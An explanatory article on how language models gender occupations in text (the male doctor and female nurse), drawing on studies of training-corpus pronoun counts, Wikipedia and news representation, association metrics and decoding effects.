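# Gender stereotypes about occupations in language models: how text about people produces the male doctor and the female nurse

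## What "gender of the topic" means

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Language models tend to write "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, even when nothing in the text gives either person's gender. Researchers study this tendency as a form of gender bias, specifically in how a text portrays the people it is about, who may not be its writer or readers.

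Suppose a hospital employee types a note: "The doctor finished the round late. The nurse had already left the charts by the door." Asked to liven it up, a model returns: "The doctor finally finished his round, hours late. The nurse, bless her, had already left the charts by the door." The original note had no pronouns, so the model added both genders based on the job titles alone. The rewrite didn't require this, since "the round" would have worked as well as "his round".

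The hospital note is made up, but real models do the same. In the spring of 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite each of 640 short English texts once as journalism and once as comedy (*ProText*, 2026). When a text didn't specify a person's gender, the models commonly added one that fit the stereotype, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Kotek and colleagues call this gendering. Misgendering is a different error, in which the gendered word contradicts the person's actual gender. One of the texts calls a firefighter "she", so a rewrite that changed this to "he" would misgender her. The hospital note gives no gender that a rewrite could contradict.

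### About, to and as

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook's AI research group, divides gender bias by the role a person plays in speech or writing. Bias can arise in speaking about a person (the topic), to a person (the addressee) or as a person (the speaker or author).

"The doctor asked me to tell you that the results are back" involves a doctor, a speaker and a listener, and doesn't give anyone's gender. The doctor is the topic, so the gender of the topic is the doctor's gender. "The doctor asked me to tell you that she has the results back" makes the doctor a woman and still doesn't give the gender of the speaker or listener. "Sir, the doctor asked me to tell you that the results are back" makes only the listener a man, and "The doctor asked me, as your mother, to tell you that the results are back" makes only the speaker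 a woman. The writer's gender doesn't affect the gender of the topic either, so a woman who writes "the surgeon washed his hands" has written about a man.

A skew in one role is weak evidence of a skew in the others. *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) examines the gender a model speaks as, using Bark, which reads text aloud and must pick a voice. Given the names of professions, Bark showed no strong stereotyped pattern, and it used a female voice for "CEO", "cook" and "analyst", all of which the study counts as male-associated. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) covers speaker and addressee together, comparing the topics of two-line dialogues across the four pairings of female and male speakers and addressees. Neither design would show which pronoun a model uses for a nurse. Dinan and colleagues found the same separation between roles in a classifier they had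 trained to label the gender of the topic, which was right 70% of the time on that task and 44% of the time on the gender of the addressee.

English shows the gender of the topic far more readily than the gender of the speaker or addressee, because "I" and "you" are the same for everyone. An English speaker can write a whole letter without disclosing either party's gender, but will struggle to write three sentences about a doctor without using "he", "she" or "they". Dinan and colleagues steered a text generator toward feminine language and counted the gendered words it produced. Per 1,000 utterances, there were 1,151 when it was set to speak about a woman, 246 when set to speak to one, and 227 when set to speak as one. Other languages also tend to mark gender in the third person. Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* surveyed 378 languages and found 124 that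 mark gender in such pronouns. All but two of these mark it in the third person, and the largest group, which includes English, marks it only in the third person singular.

Some text about people is written in the first person. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, collected 9,600 short machine-written stories about workers whose gender the prompt had stated, and 15.9% were in the first person with no gendered pronouns. The worker in such a story is both topic and speaker, so a count of "he" and "she" misses the story.

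### How a model arrives at a pronoun

Given the opening "The doctor said that", a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Most get a probability near zero. "He", "she" and "they" get much more, but "the" may get more than any of them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the three pronouns only with one another when they tested ten downloadable models on 60 job titles. "He" was the most likely of the three for a doctor in eight of the ten models, and "she" was the most likely for a nurse in nine.

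These probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next words slightly more likely. At this stage the model learns about nurses only from the text, so if "she" usually follows "nurse" there, the model learns to give "she" a higher probability.

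Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, so researchers can study each step. The base model trains on about 2.1 million example requests with answers, then on pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other, then on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gadhia and colleagues had to give the base model the opening of a story to complete, but they could give the later versions an instruction. They found that each post-training step made an invented worker more likely to be a woman. The pronouns a finished assistant uses therefore may not reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

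### Bias as a difference and bias as a wrong

Dinan and colleagues give "bias" a narrow statistical meaning. In a body of text without bias, as they define it, passages about women, men and people of other genders would hardly differ once one set aside explicitly gendered words such as pronouns and names. Any systematic difference that remains is bias. They looked for such differences in Wikipedia biographies by computing, for each fairly common word, the ratio

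P(word | gender) / P(word),

which is the word's frequency in text about people of one gender divided by its frequency overall. "Presiding" and "oversee" were among the verbs with the highest ratios for men; "danced", "kisses" and "cooking" were among those for women.

"Doctor" and "nurse" also fall under this definition. Unlike "mother" and "father", they can refer to anyone, but they lean statistically toward one gender, and Dinan and colleagues use them as examples of such words. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals P(gender | word) / P(gender). A score above 1 for "doctor" and men therefore means both that "doctor" is more common in text about men than in the text as a whole, and that men have a larger share of the passages containing "doctor" than of the text as a whole.

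A high ratio does not prove that anyone has done wrong. "Pregnant" is among the adjectives most typical of women's biographies, so it counts as a bias under the definition, though it is hardly objectionable. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that many people use "bias" only for socially objectionable disparities, but they do not use the word in that sense.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. They argue that researchers cannot set these questions aside for long. They distinguish allocational harms, in which a system hands out jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as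 a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. The criticism is fair, but the statistical definition is still useful. Counting pronouns can show that a model writes "he" for doctors. Showing that this harms someone takes a further argument, which will differ between a hospital note and software that screens job applicants.

### How often, and as what

Speaking-about bias covers both whether people of a given gender appear in text and what the text has them doing. Discussions often run the two together. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models, keeps them apart and illustrates the difference with four sample sentences. Three are about a mathematician, and the other has a father, son and daughter playing soccer. The four sentences contain five male words and two female ones. Around the mathematician the counts are three and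 one. The score in each case is the average distance from an even split:

- all the text: ½ × (|2/7 − ½| + |5/7 − ½|) ≈ 0.214
- around "mathematician": ½ × (|1/4 − ½| + |3/4 − ½|) = 0.25

Female words make up 29% of the gendered words in the whole sample and 25% of those around the mathematician, so little of the lean toward men in the 0.25 comes from a stereotype about mathematicians. The occupational association is how far the ratio of "she" to "he" near a job title departs from the overall ratio across all subjects.

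Two of the models that Trinley and colleagues tested, both from the older OLMo 2 family, show how far these quantities can diverge. The smaller, with about a billion parameters, preferred "he" for all 60 jobs, including nurse and receptionist. Its top choices lean entirely toward men but give no sign that it distinguishes between the jobs, though the underlying probabilities might. The larger, with seven billion parameters, preferred "she" for nearly all the jobs, including doctor, and "he" for carpenters, electricians, mechanics, paramedics and plumbers. It leans toward women overall, but the jobs for which it preferred "he" are mostly ones stereotyped as male.

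Kotek and colleagues found that the models also added "he" more often than "she" for neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", where the job carries no stereotype. This is a masculine default, and explaining it requires no belief about healthcare workers in particular.

### Yardsticks

A ratio can be called too high or too low only relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the judgment. For example, if a model writes 100 stories about engineers and makes 40 of the engineers women, that share could be too high by one baseline and too low by another.

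Compared with equal shares, women are under-represented here by ten points among the people mentioned. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses an even split as its default reference but allows others. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) also describes measures of both mention and association that use a uniform distribution as the reference.

Compared with the labour force, the same 40 are too many, since women hold well under 40% of engineering jobs in the United States. Gadhia and colleagues compare their stories with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but they say they use these as a reference point and do not think models should match them. The comparison applies to only one country and depends on fitting job titles to official categories. "Scientist", for instance, had to go under "life, physical, and social science occupations".

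Stereotype ratings are survey respondents' judgements of how male or female an occupation is. Kotek and colleagues relied partly on studies of this kind to label their job titles. Comparing a model with these ratings shows whether its choices rank occupations in the order people expect, so forty women among the engineers mean little without the counts for nurses and plumbers.

Another option is to leave gender unstated. Kotek and colleagues apply this to rewriting, where a model may use pronouns that fit the cues in the source, "they", or no pronoun. Any gendered pronoun it adds without such cues is an error. By that rule, all 100 engineer stories fail, the 60 about men and the 40 about women alike. The researchers note an exception, since writing "they" for somebody who has asked for "she" can itself be misgendering.

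### Beyond "he" and "she"

Most studies count only "he" and "she", partly for practical reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into women and men, so Gadhia and colleagues did the same. Trinley and colleagues included "they" but left out "xe", a newer pronoun that some non-binary people use, because such pronouns are so rare in training text that models usually process them in fragments. Dinan and colleagues used a "neutral" label alongside masculine, feminine and unknown, but it covered both non-binary people and talking trees.

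*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) counts non-binary people separately in its tally of invented characters. About 86% of the nurses GPT-5 invented were women, 12% were men and 2% were non-binary. GPT-4 invented no non-binary nurses.

A ratio of "she" to "he" measures none of this. A model that never writes about a non-binary doctor can score perfectly on it, even though Blodgett and colleagues list the failure to recognise a group's existence among representational harms. The ratio also doesn't measure how a model handles "they". One of the texts that Kotek and colleagues used introduces a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and calls him "they". Gemini's rewrite replaces him with a household, the Jacksons.

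## Who gets written about: counts of people in text

About one in five biographies on the English-language Wikipedia is about a woman. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors who write missing articles about women, counted 435,186 out of 2,135,812 on 20 June 2026, or 20.38%, up from 15.53% in October 2014. The share rises slowly because the existing articles, which are mostly about men, still count toward the total. Women accounted for 28% of the growth in biographies in 2025, which raised their overall share by about a quarter of a percentage point. To reach half, editors would have to add about 1.27 million biographies of women and none of men, which would take about 70 years at the rate they added biographies of women in 2025.

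Sport accounts for much of the gap among younger people. Women are 24.5% of the living people born in the 1990s who have a biography, but 50.5% of those who are not athletes. Athletes outnumber everyone else in that age group by more than five to one, and four in five of them are men. Among people born in the 1940s, leaving out athletes raises the share of women only from 19.3% to 22.7%.

Whether 20% is too low depends on what it is compared with. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, doubts that half is the right target, because history did not give women and men equal chances of becoming notable. Koren looked at the lists of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women were 9 of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 topics, 200 of 1,955 on a list of 10,000, and 2,463 of 14,645 on a list of 50,000. The share rises from 8% to 17%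 as the lists lengthen, and would have to reach about half on a list of everyone who ever lived. Koren extended the curve and estimated roughly 25% for an encyclopedia with two million biographies. Koren calls the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific". Wikipedia's editors also choose the names on the lists, so any bias they have affects the estimate.

News coverage is similarly lopsided. Every five years since 1995, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project have recorded who appears in a single day's news. On 6 May 2025 they covered 30,049 articles containing 58,563 people in 94 countries, according to *Who Makes the News?* (2025) by WACC, the communication-rights organisation that coordinates the project. WACC's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025) reports that women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news. That share is nine percentage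 points higher than in 1995, but it has risen only two points in the past fifteen years. Regional shares range from 19% in Asia and the Middle East to about 40% in North America.

The news also presents women and men in different roles. Women appear mostly as eyewitnesses or voices of popular opinion, and less often as experts. In stories about gender-based violence, journalists left out the occupation of 31% of the women and 16% of the men. When they gave one, the women were most often celebrities, homemakers and children, and the men criminals, legal professionals and police. These stories make up less than 2% of the news, so the occupations may differ in other coverage.

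### Pronouns in training text

Nobody can look up the gender of everyone mentioned in a training set, so researchers usually count pronouns. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) examined four bodies of text used to train the leading language models of the time. They separately counted the sentences containing any form of "he", "she" and "they". For each pronoun, they also counted how many of these sentences mentioned a job held mostly by men, and how many mentioned one held mostly by women, according to US Department of Labor figures. Dividing their counts for "he" by those for "she" gives the following ratios.

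| Text | Models trained on it | "He" sentences per "she" sentence | With a male-dominated job | With a female-dominated job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark | ELMo | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| BooksCorpus | BERT, GPT | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| WebText (sample) | GPT-2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

"He" is more common than "she" in all four corpora, even alongside jobs held mostly by women. The association between gender and occupation appears only when the ratio for a group of jobs is compared with the ratio for the whole corpus. In the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, female-dominated jobs have 2.2 sentences with "he" for each one with "she", which leans toward women compared with the overall ratio of 3.3. In Wikipedia, female-dominated jobs match the overall ratio, and only male-dominated jobs show the association. BooksCorpus has the most even ratio, which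 Tan and Celis attribute to fiction having more equal numbers of women and men.

These job counts are coarse. "The nurse handed him the chart" counts as a nurse with a male pronoun, although "him" refers to somebody else. Averaging over a list of jobs also hides differences between them, and researchers have since counted pronouns for each job separately in Dolma, an openly published training set.

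Later and larger training sets also contain "he" more often than "she". *MISGENDERED* (2023) reports 552.7 million uses of "he" and 348.0 million of "she" in C4, a cleaned-up copy of part of the web, or 1.6 "he" for each "she". In the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books and papers, it reports 161.9 million and 68.0 million, or 2.4 "he" for each "she".

In the training data for Meta's Llama 2 models, forms of "she" occurred in 28% of the documents that had gender pronouns, and forms of "he" occurred in more, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The developers warned that the model might therefore learn less about the contexts in which "she" appears and write "he" more often. Forms of "he" are also more common in *BeanCounter* (2024), a training set made from company filings. They appear in 49% of the filings that contain "he", "she" or "they", while forms of "she" appear in 30%. Counting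 by document probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since a filing with fifty uses of "he" and one of "she" counts once for each pronoun.

"She" also occurs near a narrower range of words. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that 66% of distinct words in the Pile occur at least once near "he" and 44% near "she". Part of this gap arises because "she" is rarer and so has fewer chances to appear near an uncommon word. Stray Spanish text may also raise the count for "he", which is a form of the Spanish verb for "to have".

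Counting pronouns gives a slightly different gender balance from counting people. *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature* (2022) compared several measures on the same books and found that 78% of characters were male, but only 74% of pronouns were. The women in these books must therefore get somewhat more pronouns each, on average, than the men. The gap between the two measures is small compared with the gender imbalance itself, but it can be reversed in other kinds of text.

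### Labelling text by its topic

Researchers can also use pronoun counts to label text for training a classifier. Dinan and colleagues took Wikipedia pages whose titles a program recognised as people's names and labelled each page by its counts of "he", "she" and "they". They then gave every paragraph the label of its page, which yielded about 10 million masculine examples, 1 million feminine and 1 million neutral.

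About 9% of the gendered examples were labeled as being about women, at a time when about 18% of the biographies were about women. Rounding to whole millions explains only part of the difference. Men's pages may also have been longer, and some labels are probably wrong, since a page about a woman that dwells on her husband's career can contain more "he" than "she".

Dinan and colleagues ranked the words typical of each gender by P(word | gender) / P(word), and their lists show errors in the other direction. "Steamed" tops the list of verbs for women, which also includes "towed", and the adverbs for women include "aground". These words presumably describe ships, which writers often call "she" and which often have people's names.

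The ratio itself also treats the two groups unequally. Because it equals P(gender | word) / P(gender), it can be at most 1 / P(gender). If the words came from text with the same 10:1:1 mix, then

- a word that occurs only in text about men scores 12/10 = 1.2
- a word that occurs only in text about women scores 12/1 = 12

Text about men makes up so much of the total that hardly any word can stand out as typical of it. This may be why the men's adjectives ("akin", "24-hour", "weird", "factual") look random. Several of the women's adjectives refer to gender or sexuality ("female", "feminine", "feminist", "lesbian", "transgender"), while none of the men's do.

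### What the classifier learned

Labels from pronoun counts are too noisy for a fair test, so Dinan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write a test set. Pairs of workers playing invented personas chatted about a Wikipedia biography. Other workers then rewrote each line to indicate whether the person discussed, the person addressed or the speaker was a man or a woman. Adding "my friend and her dog" would mark a line as being about a woman, but "my friend" alone wouldn't. These workers also rated how sure a reader would be of the gender. The set has 785 lines for the gender of the person discussed, 793 for the person addressed and 767 for the speaker.

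The classifier trained only on the gender of the topic did better on lines about women (77%) than on lines about men (64%). A classifier trained on all three roles together was less accurate on the topic (63%, against 70% for the topic-only classifier) but reached 78% for the addressee and 72% for the speaker. The classifier trained only on the addressee learned almost nothing. It answered "masculine" nearly every time, so it got 95% of the masculine lines right and 3% of the feminine ones.

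"He", "she" and first names make it easy to detect the gender of the person being written about, so Dinan and colleagues also trained classifiers on Wikipedia text with these clues removed. They first used a word list to remove explicitly gendered words, then removed names as well. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training text | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Average |
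|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 88.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Without gendered words | 86.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Without gendered words or names | 82.1 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 |

Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time. The last classifier was right 73.3% of the time, so the remaining words, such as those for jobs, activities and relationships, still held a good deal of information about gender. The separate columns are erratic, though. Accuracy on feminine text falls by 14 points when the gendered words are removed, then rises by 8 when the names are removed too, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

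The test shows that Wikipedia's text about women differs in content from its text about men, but not that editors describe a female surgeon differently from a male one. If many of the men are footballers and many of the women are actresses, the classifier can predict gender largely from job-related words such as "goalkeeper". When Dinan and colleagues scored about 65,000 biographies with the classifier trained on all three roles, five of the ten most masculine pages were about orchestral conductors, and many of the most feminine were about film actresses of the mid-twentieth century. They attribute the conductors to the historical shortage of women in that profession. To separate the effect of the job from the way people write about whoever holds it, researchers would need to compare men and women within one profession.

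Dinan and colleagues also used the classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments. They put each label in front of its comment as a control token (a tag such as "ABOUT:feminine") and trained their text generator on the result, so that a tag in front of a new prompt would steer the reply. Masculine words made up 92% of the gendered words in replies with the tag for speaking about a man, and 20% in replies with the tag for speaking about a woman.

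The tag changed more than pronouns. The generator was asked whether being vegan means not wanting to be a superhero. With the tag for speaking about a woman, it produced the reply that she's a girl and "can't be a superhero". One reply is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model that learns gender from ordinary text can learn what people say about women along with the word "she".

### "Person" and "man"

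Counting "he" and "she" leaves out most mentions of people, which use words such as "person", "someone" or "humanity". Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, asked whether writers use these words more like words for men or more like words for women. They used a 2017 copy of a large part of the web, with over 630 billion words.

Bailey and colleagues used word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to occur with. Words that occur with similar words have similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how close the lists are. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.017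 on average. This is a medium-sized effect (d = 0.465, where d is the difference in standard deviations), well below the 1.24 that earlier work found for the association of science with men and arts with women.

The same lean appeared in 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs for what people do. Words for women were also closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits they considered typical of men, such as "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. This text apparently describes women in more stereotyped terms than it does men.

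English writers have long used "he" and "man" for people in general. This habit could produce the pattern even if writers had no preference for men as examples, so Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis without such words. The pattern remained. It also appeared in medical text and with another method of computing the embeddings.

They also checked whether words for men were more common than words for women, and found no significant difference. This is surprising given the pronoun counts, but both results can be true. Each list has fewer than forty words, and their frequencies vary widely, from "he" to "laddie", so a test could easily miss a real gap. Still, the result suggests that the resemblance between "person" and "man" isn't only due to men being mentioned more often. The resemblance also fits the masculine default that models show when they rewrite text.

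### People who do not exist

Most text about people is constrained by who did what, so a reporter at a summit of male presidents will write "he" a lot. Linguists who make up sentences to illustrate grammar have no such constraint, because they can choose what John and Mary do. Children's writers are similarly free to choose the gender of their animal characters.

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences*, Kotek, Dockum and colleagues extracted 30,591 examples from articles published in three linguistics journals between 1997 and 2018. Students recorded the gender of every third-person human "argument", a phrase that fills a role such as subject or object. There were 12,006 male arguments, 5,670 female ones and 7,409 with no clear gender. "John" appeared 2,144 times, more than twice as often as "Mary".

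The roles in the sentences also differ by gender. Among arguments with an occupation, 450 were male and 164 female, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, compared with 2.1 to 1 overall. Women were only 32% of the gendered arguments but 57% of those described by a family relationship, such as wife or mother. The pronouns are more skewed than the people, with 3,507 masculine and 1,279 feminine, or 2.7 to 1, so counting only "he" and "she" here would overstate how far men outnumber women.

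Female and male linguists included women in their examples at similar rates. Women made up 35.5% of the gendered arguments in female linguists' examples and 31.7% in male linguists' examples. The share of female arguments rose by about five percentage points in twenty years, and Kotek and colleagues estimate that parity is at least fifty years away at that rate. The gender balance was nearly the same in English examples as in examples from other languages.

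Linguists invent these sentences, so a shortage of notable women in history can't directly cause the imbalance. Illustrating word order doesn't require two men for every woman either. The cause could be habit, since linguists copy examples from one another and conventionally use the name "John". The writers' picture of the world may also shape whom they imagine.

### The world, the writer and the unexpected

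A count may be skewed because fewer women hold the position that the text covers, because editors and reporters choose men more often from the people available, or because writers mention gender only when it is unexpected. These causes can produce the same count, so telling them apart requires information from outside the text.

A list of everyone who could have had a Wikipedia article can help distinguish a gender gap in the profession from one in editors' choices about whom to cover. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) describes a study in which David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of the leading US research universities, then checked who had a Wikipedia biography. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely than the men to have one. The difference reversed in 2022, and by 2024 the women were 25% more likely to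 have one.

Women are 36% of the people on that list, so a 25% advantage gives them roughly 41% of the biographies. That share is below half because faculties have fewer women than men. It is above women's 36% share of the profession because of Wikipedia or whatever else makes a professor worth an article.

Editors' campaigns probably explain much of the reversal. Members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women added since 2015. The women with biographies also had fewer publications and citations than the men, which suggests a lower bar for women, though the women also had shorter careers. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany likewise found women more likely to have a page on the German Wikipedia, but only in science and technology subjects. However, editors have also been more likely to propose deleting biographies of women than those of men, according to research by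 Francesca Tripodi reported in Fortune's *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021).

The third possibility concerns how writers refer to people they have already chosen to write about, so even a complete list of those people wouldn't settle it. Suppose a newspaper covers 80 male surgeons and 20 female ones, and writes "surgeon" for each man and "female surgeon" for each woman. Counting the words "male" and "female" next to "surgeon" would give 20 women and no men, while counting pronouns in the same articles would give mostly men. If the newspaper also prints advice that "a surgeon should wash his hands", the count of masculine pronouns goes up even though the advice isn't about a particular man.

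The training data for Llama 2 shows the same kind of split, with "she" in fewer documents than "he" but "female" in more than "male". The adjectives from Wikipedia biographies fit this too, since "female" is typical of pages about women and has no counterpart on the men's list. Writers seem to state a woman's gender outright and leave a man's to the pronoun, though medical and commercial uses of "female" could also contribute to the Llama 2 figure.

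## How unequal text becomes a stereotyped pronoun

A language model doesn't store a table of pronoun counts, but pretraining pushes its predictions toward the proportions in the text. Suppose "The doctor said that" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "he" 90 times and "she" 10 times. Each time, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. This penalty is called the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, the average penalty is

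−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q)

- with "she" at 50%, the penalty is 0.69
- with "she" at 10%, it is 0.33
- with "she" at 1%, it is 0.47

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 10%, which is its share in the text. A model that gives "he" more than 90% lowers its penalty slightly on the ninety sentences about men but raises it by more on the ten about women. Pretraining therefore discourages both exaggerating the imbalance and evening it out.

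Real models come reasonably close to this ideal after pretraining. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives calibration from the cross-entropy loss and notes that base models are often calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration after pretraining and after training on example answers, but not after later stages that reward preferred answers. Both papers mainly study answers to questions, so applying their results to pronouns is an inference.

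Models learn the overall proportions first. Without information about the context, a model's best prediction for each word is the word's overall frequency. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) found that translation models predict almost exactly these frequencies early in training, whatever the context. The paper also shows that a prediction can be split into a factor for overall frequency and a factor for context. Some models keep part of the frequency factor in an identifiable place. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one small set of parameters from the last step of the smallest version of GPT-2 moved its predictions far from the word frequencies of its training text. The same change barely moved the largest version's predictions, so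 that version must encode frequency elsewhere.

### Splitting the odds in two

The same split works for pronouns. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures whether two words occur together more often than they would by chance:

PMI(w, she) = log [ P(w, she) / (P(w) × P(she)) ]

Here P(w, she) is the probability of finding the word w and "she" close together. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* counts pairs within a window of ten words. If the two words occur independently, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. If they appear together more often than chance predicts, the PMI is positive.

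Subtracting the same quantity for "he" gives a score for the word's lean toward one pronoun:

δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

Since P(w, she) / P(w) is the probability of "she" given w, the score expands to

δ(w) = log [ P(she | w) / P(she) ] − log [ P(he | w) / P(he) ]

Regrouping the terms gives

log [ P(she | w) / P(he | w) ] = log [ P(she) / P(he) ] + δ(w)

The odds of "she" are the probability of "she" divided by the probability of "he". The log-odds of "she" near a word w equal the log of the overall pronoun ratio plus the occupational association, δ(w). This holds for any text because it follows from the definitions.

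If δ is in natural logarithms, the odds near a word are the overall odds multiplied by e^δ. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that this multiplier is also how many times as likely the word is to appear near female terms as near male ones. They used eight female terms, including "she", "woman" and "daughter", and eight male terms. In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" had a δ of 1.316, a multiplier of about 3.7.

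That is a strong association, but Tan and Celis counted about 3.4 Wikipedia sentences with "he" for each one with "she". Dividing 3.7 by 3.4 gives odds of about 1.1, so "she" would make up only about 52% of the two pronouns near "nurse". The calculation is rough because the two studies counted different things in different copies of Wikipedia, but it suggests that a strong association may only just outweigh the shortage of women in the text.

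The score also depends on which gendered words define it. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* recomputed δ with other pairs of gendered words, and the rankings from "wife" and "husband" were opposite to those from several other pairs, presumably because "wife" often appears in text about men.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has one "she" for every three uses of "he". "Doctor" has a multiplier of 1/3 and "nurse" a multiplier of 9. A third word, say "resident", has no association, so its multiplier is 1. The odds of "she" are then

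- near "doctor", 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is 10%
- near "nurse", 1/3 × 9 = 3, which is 75%
- near "resident", 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, which is 25%

Now suppose someone triples every passage about a woman, whatever her job. The overall ratio of women to men rises to 1:1, and the multipliers stay the same. Tripling those passages again raises the ratio to 3:1.

| "She" to "he" overall | "She" near "doctor" | "She" near "resident" | "She" near "nurse" |
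|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 1:1 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 3:1 | 50% | 75% | 96% |

Women become more common in every column, but the order of the jobs doesn't change. The odds of a woman are 27 times as high for "nurse" as for "doctor" in every row, even the last, where half the doctors are women. The gap in percentage points is misleading here because it falls from 65 in the first two rows to 46 in the third, although the association stays the same.

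Under-representation of women alone explains the masculine default. In the first row, "resident" gets "he" three times out of four even though nothing links residents with men. Under-representation can't explain the female nurse, because it can only push "nurse" toward "he", so the word must have its own association with women. At a 1:3 ratio of women to men, the multiplier for that association has to exceed 3 before "she" becomes more likely than "he".

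The overall ratio of "she" to "he" can also make equally strong stereotypes look unequal. If one job has a multiplier of 9 and another has 1/9, then at 1:3 the first gets "she" 75% of the time and the second gets "he" 96% of the time. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) found a similar asymmetry in one of its tests, where models predicted a man for male-dominated jobs 84% to 100% of the time, but a woman for female-dominated jobs only 54% to 86% of the time. The paper interprets this as a weaker association for female-dominated jobs. That may be right, but a shortage of women in the text could produce the same figures even if the associations were equally strong.

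### Choosing a word

The model supplies only probabilities, and the software around it picks the word. One method, sampling, draws a word at random in proportion to its probability. If "she" has a 75% chance for a nurse, about 750 of 1,000 samples will use "she". Greedy choice always takes the most likely word, so all 1,000 will use "she". It also reduces the chance of "she" from 10% to zero for "doctor" and from 25% to zero for "resident". The choice rule alone amplifies the imbalance, even if the probabilities match the training text perfectly.

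Greedy choice can also hide an association. If "nurse" had a multiplier of 2 instead of 9, "she" would have a probability of 40% at 1:3, and greedy choice would give "he" for both doctors and nurses. This may have happened with the small OLMo 2 model that preferred "he" for all 60 jobs.

A setting called temperature divides the log-odds and gives a range of options between the two methods. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as it approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so "she" rises from 75% to 90% for the nurse and falls from 10% to about 1% for the doctor. Low temperatures can turn even a near-tie into a clear preference, as *SPAGBias* (2026) observed when a model gave almost equal probabilities to answers about a man and a woman.

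In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of generating translations from German to English: sampling and beam search, which looks for a likely sentence by keeping several candidates as it goes. Sampling produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the reference translation had it, and beam search in 4%. However, they matched the two systems on translation quality by giving the beam-search model far less training, which could also have affected the result. Their results with fully trained models are more convincing. In these, beam search favoured whichever pronouns were more common in the training text. In translations into English, these were male pronouns. In translations into German, beam search favoured "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", over the less common "er" ("he").

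An average over many jobs can hide all this. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-word model, write stories about workers in 60 occupations. Women were 78.6% of the protagonists with sampling at temperature 1 and 81.7% with greedy choice. Greedy choice gives the same story every time for a given prompt, so each prompt's share of women must have gone to either 0% or 100%. The average can still change little because movements in opposite directions can cancel out.

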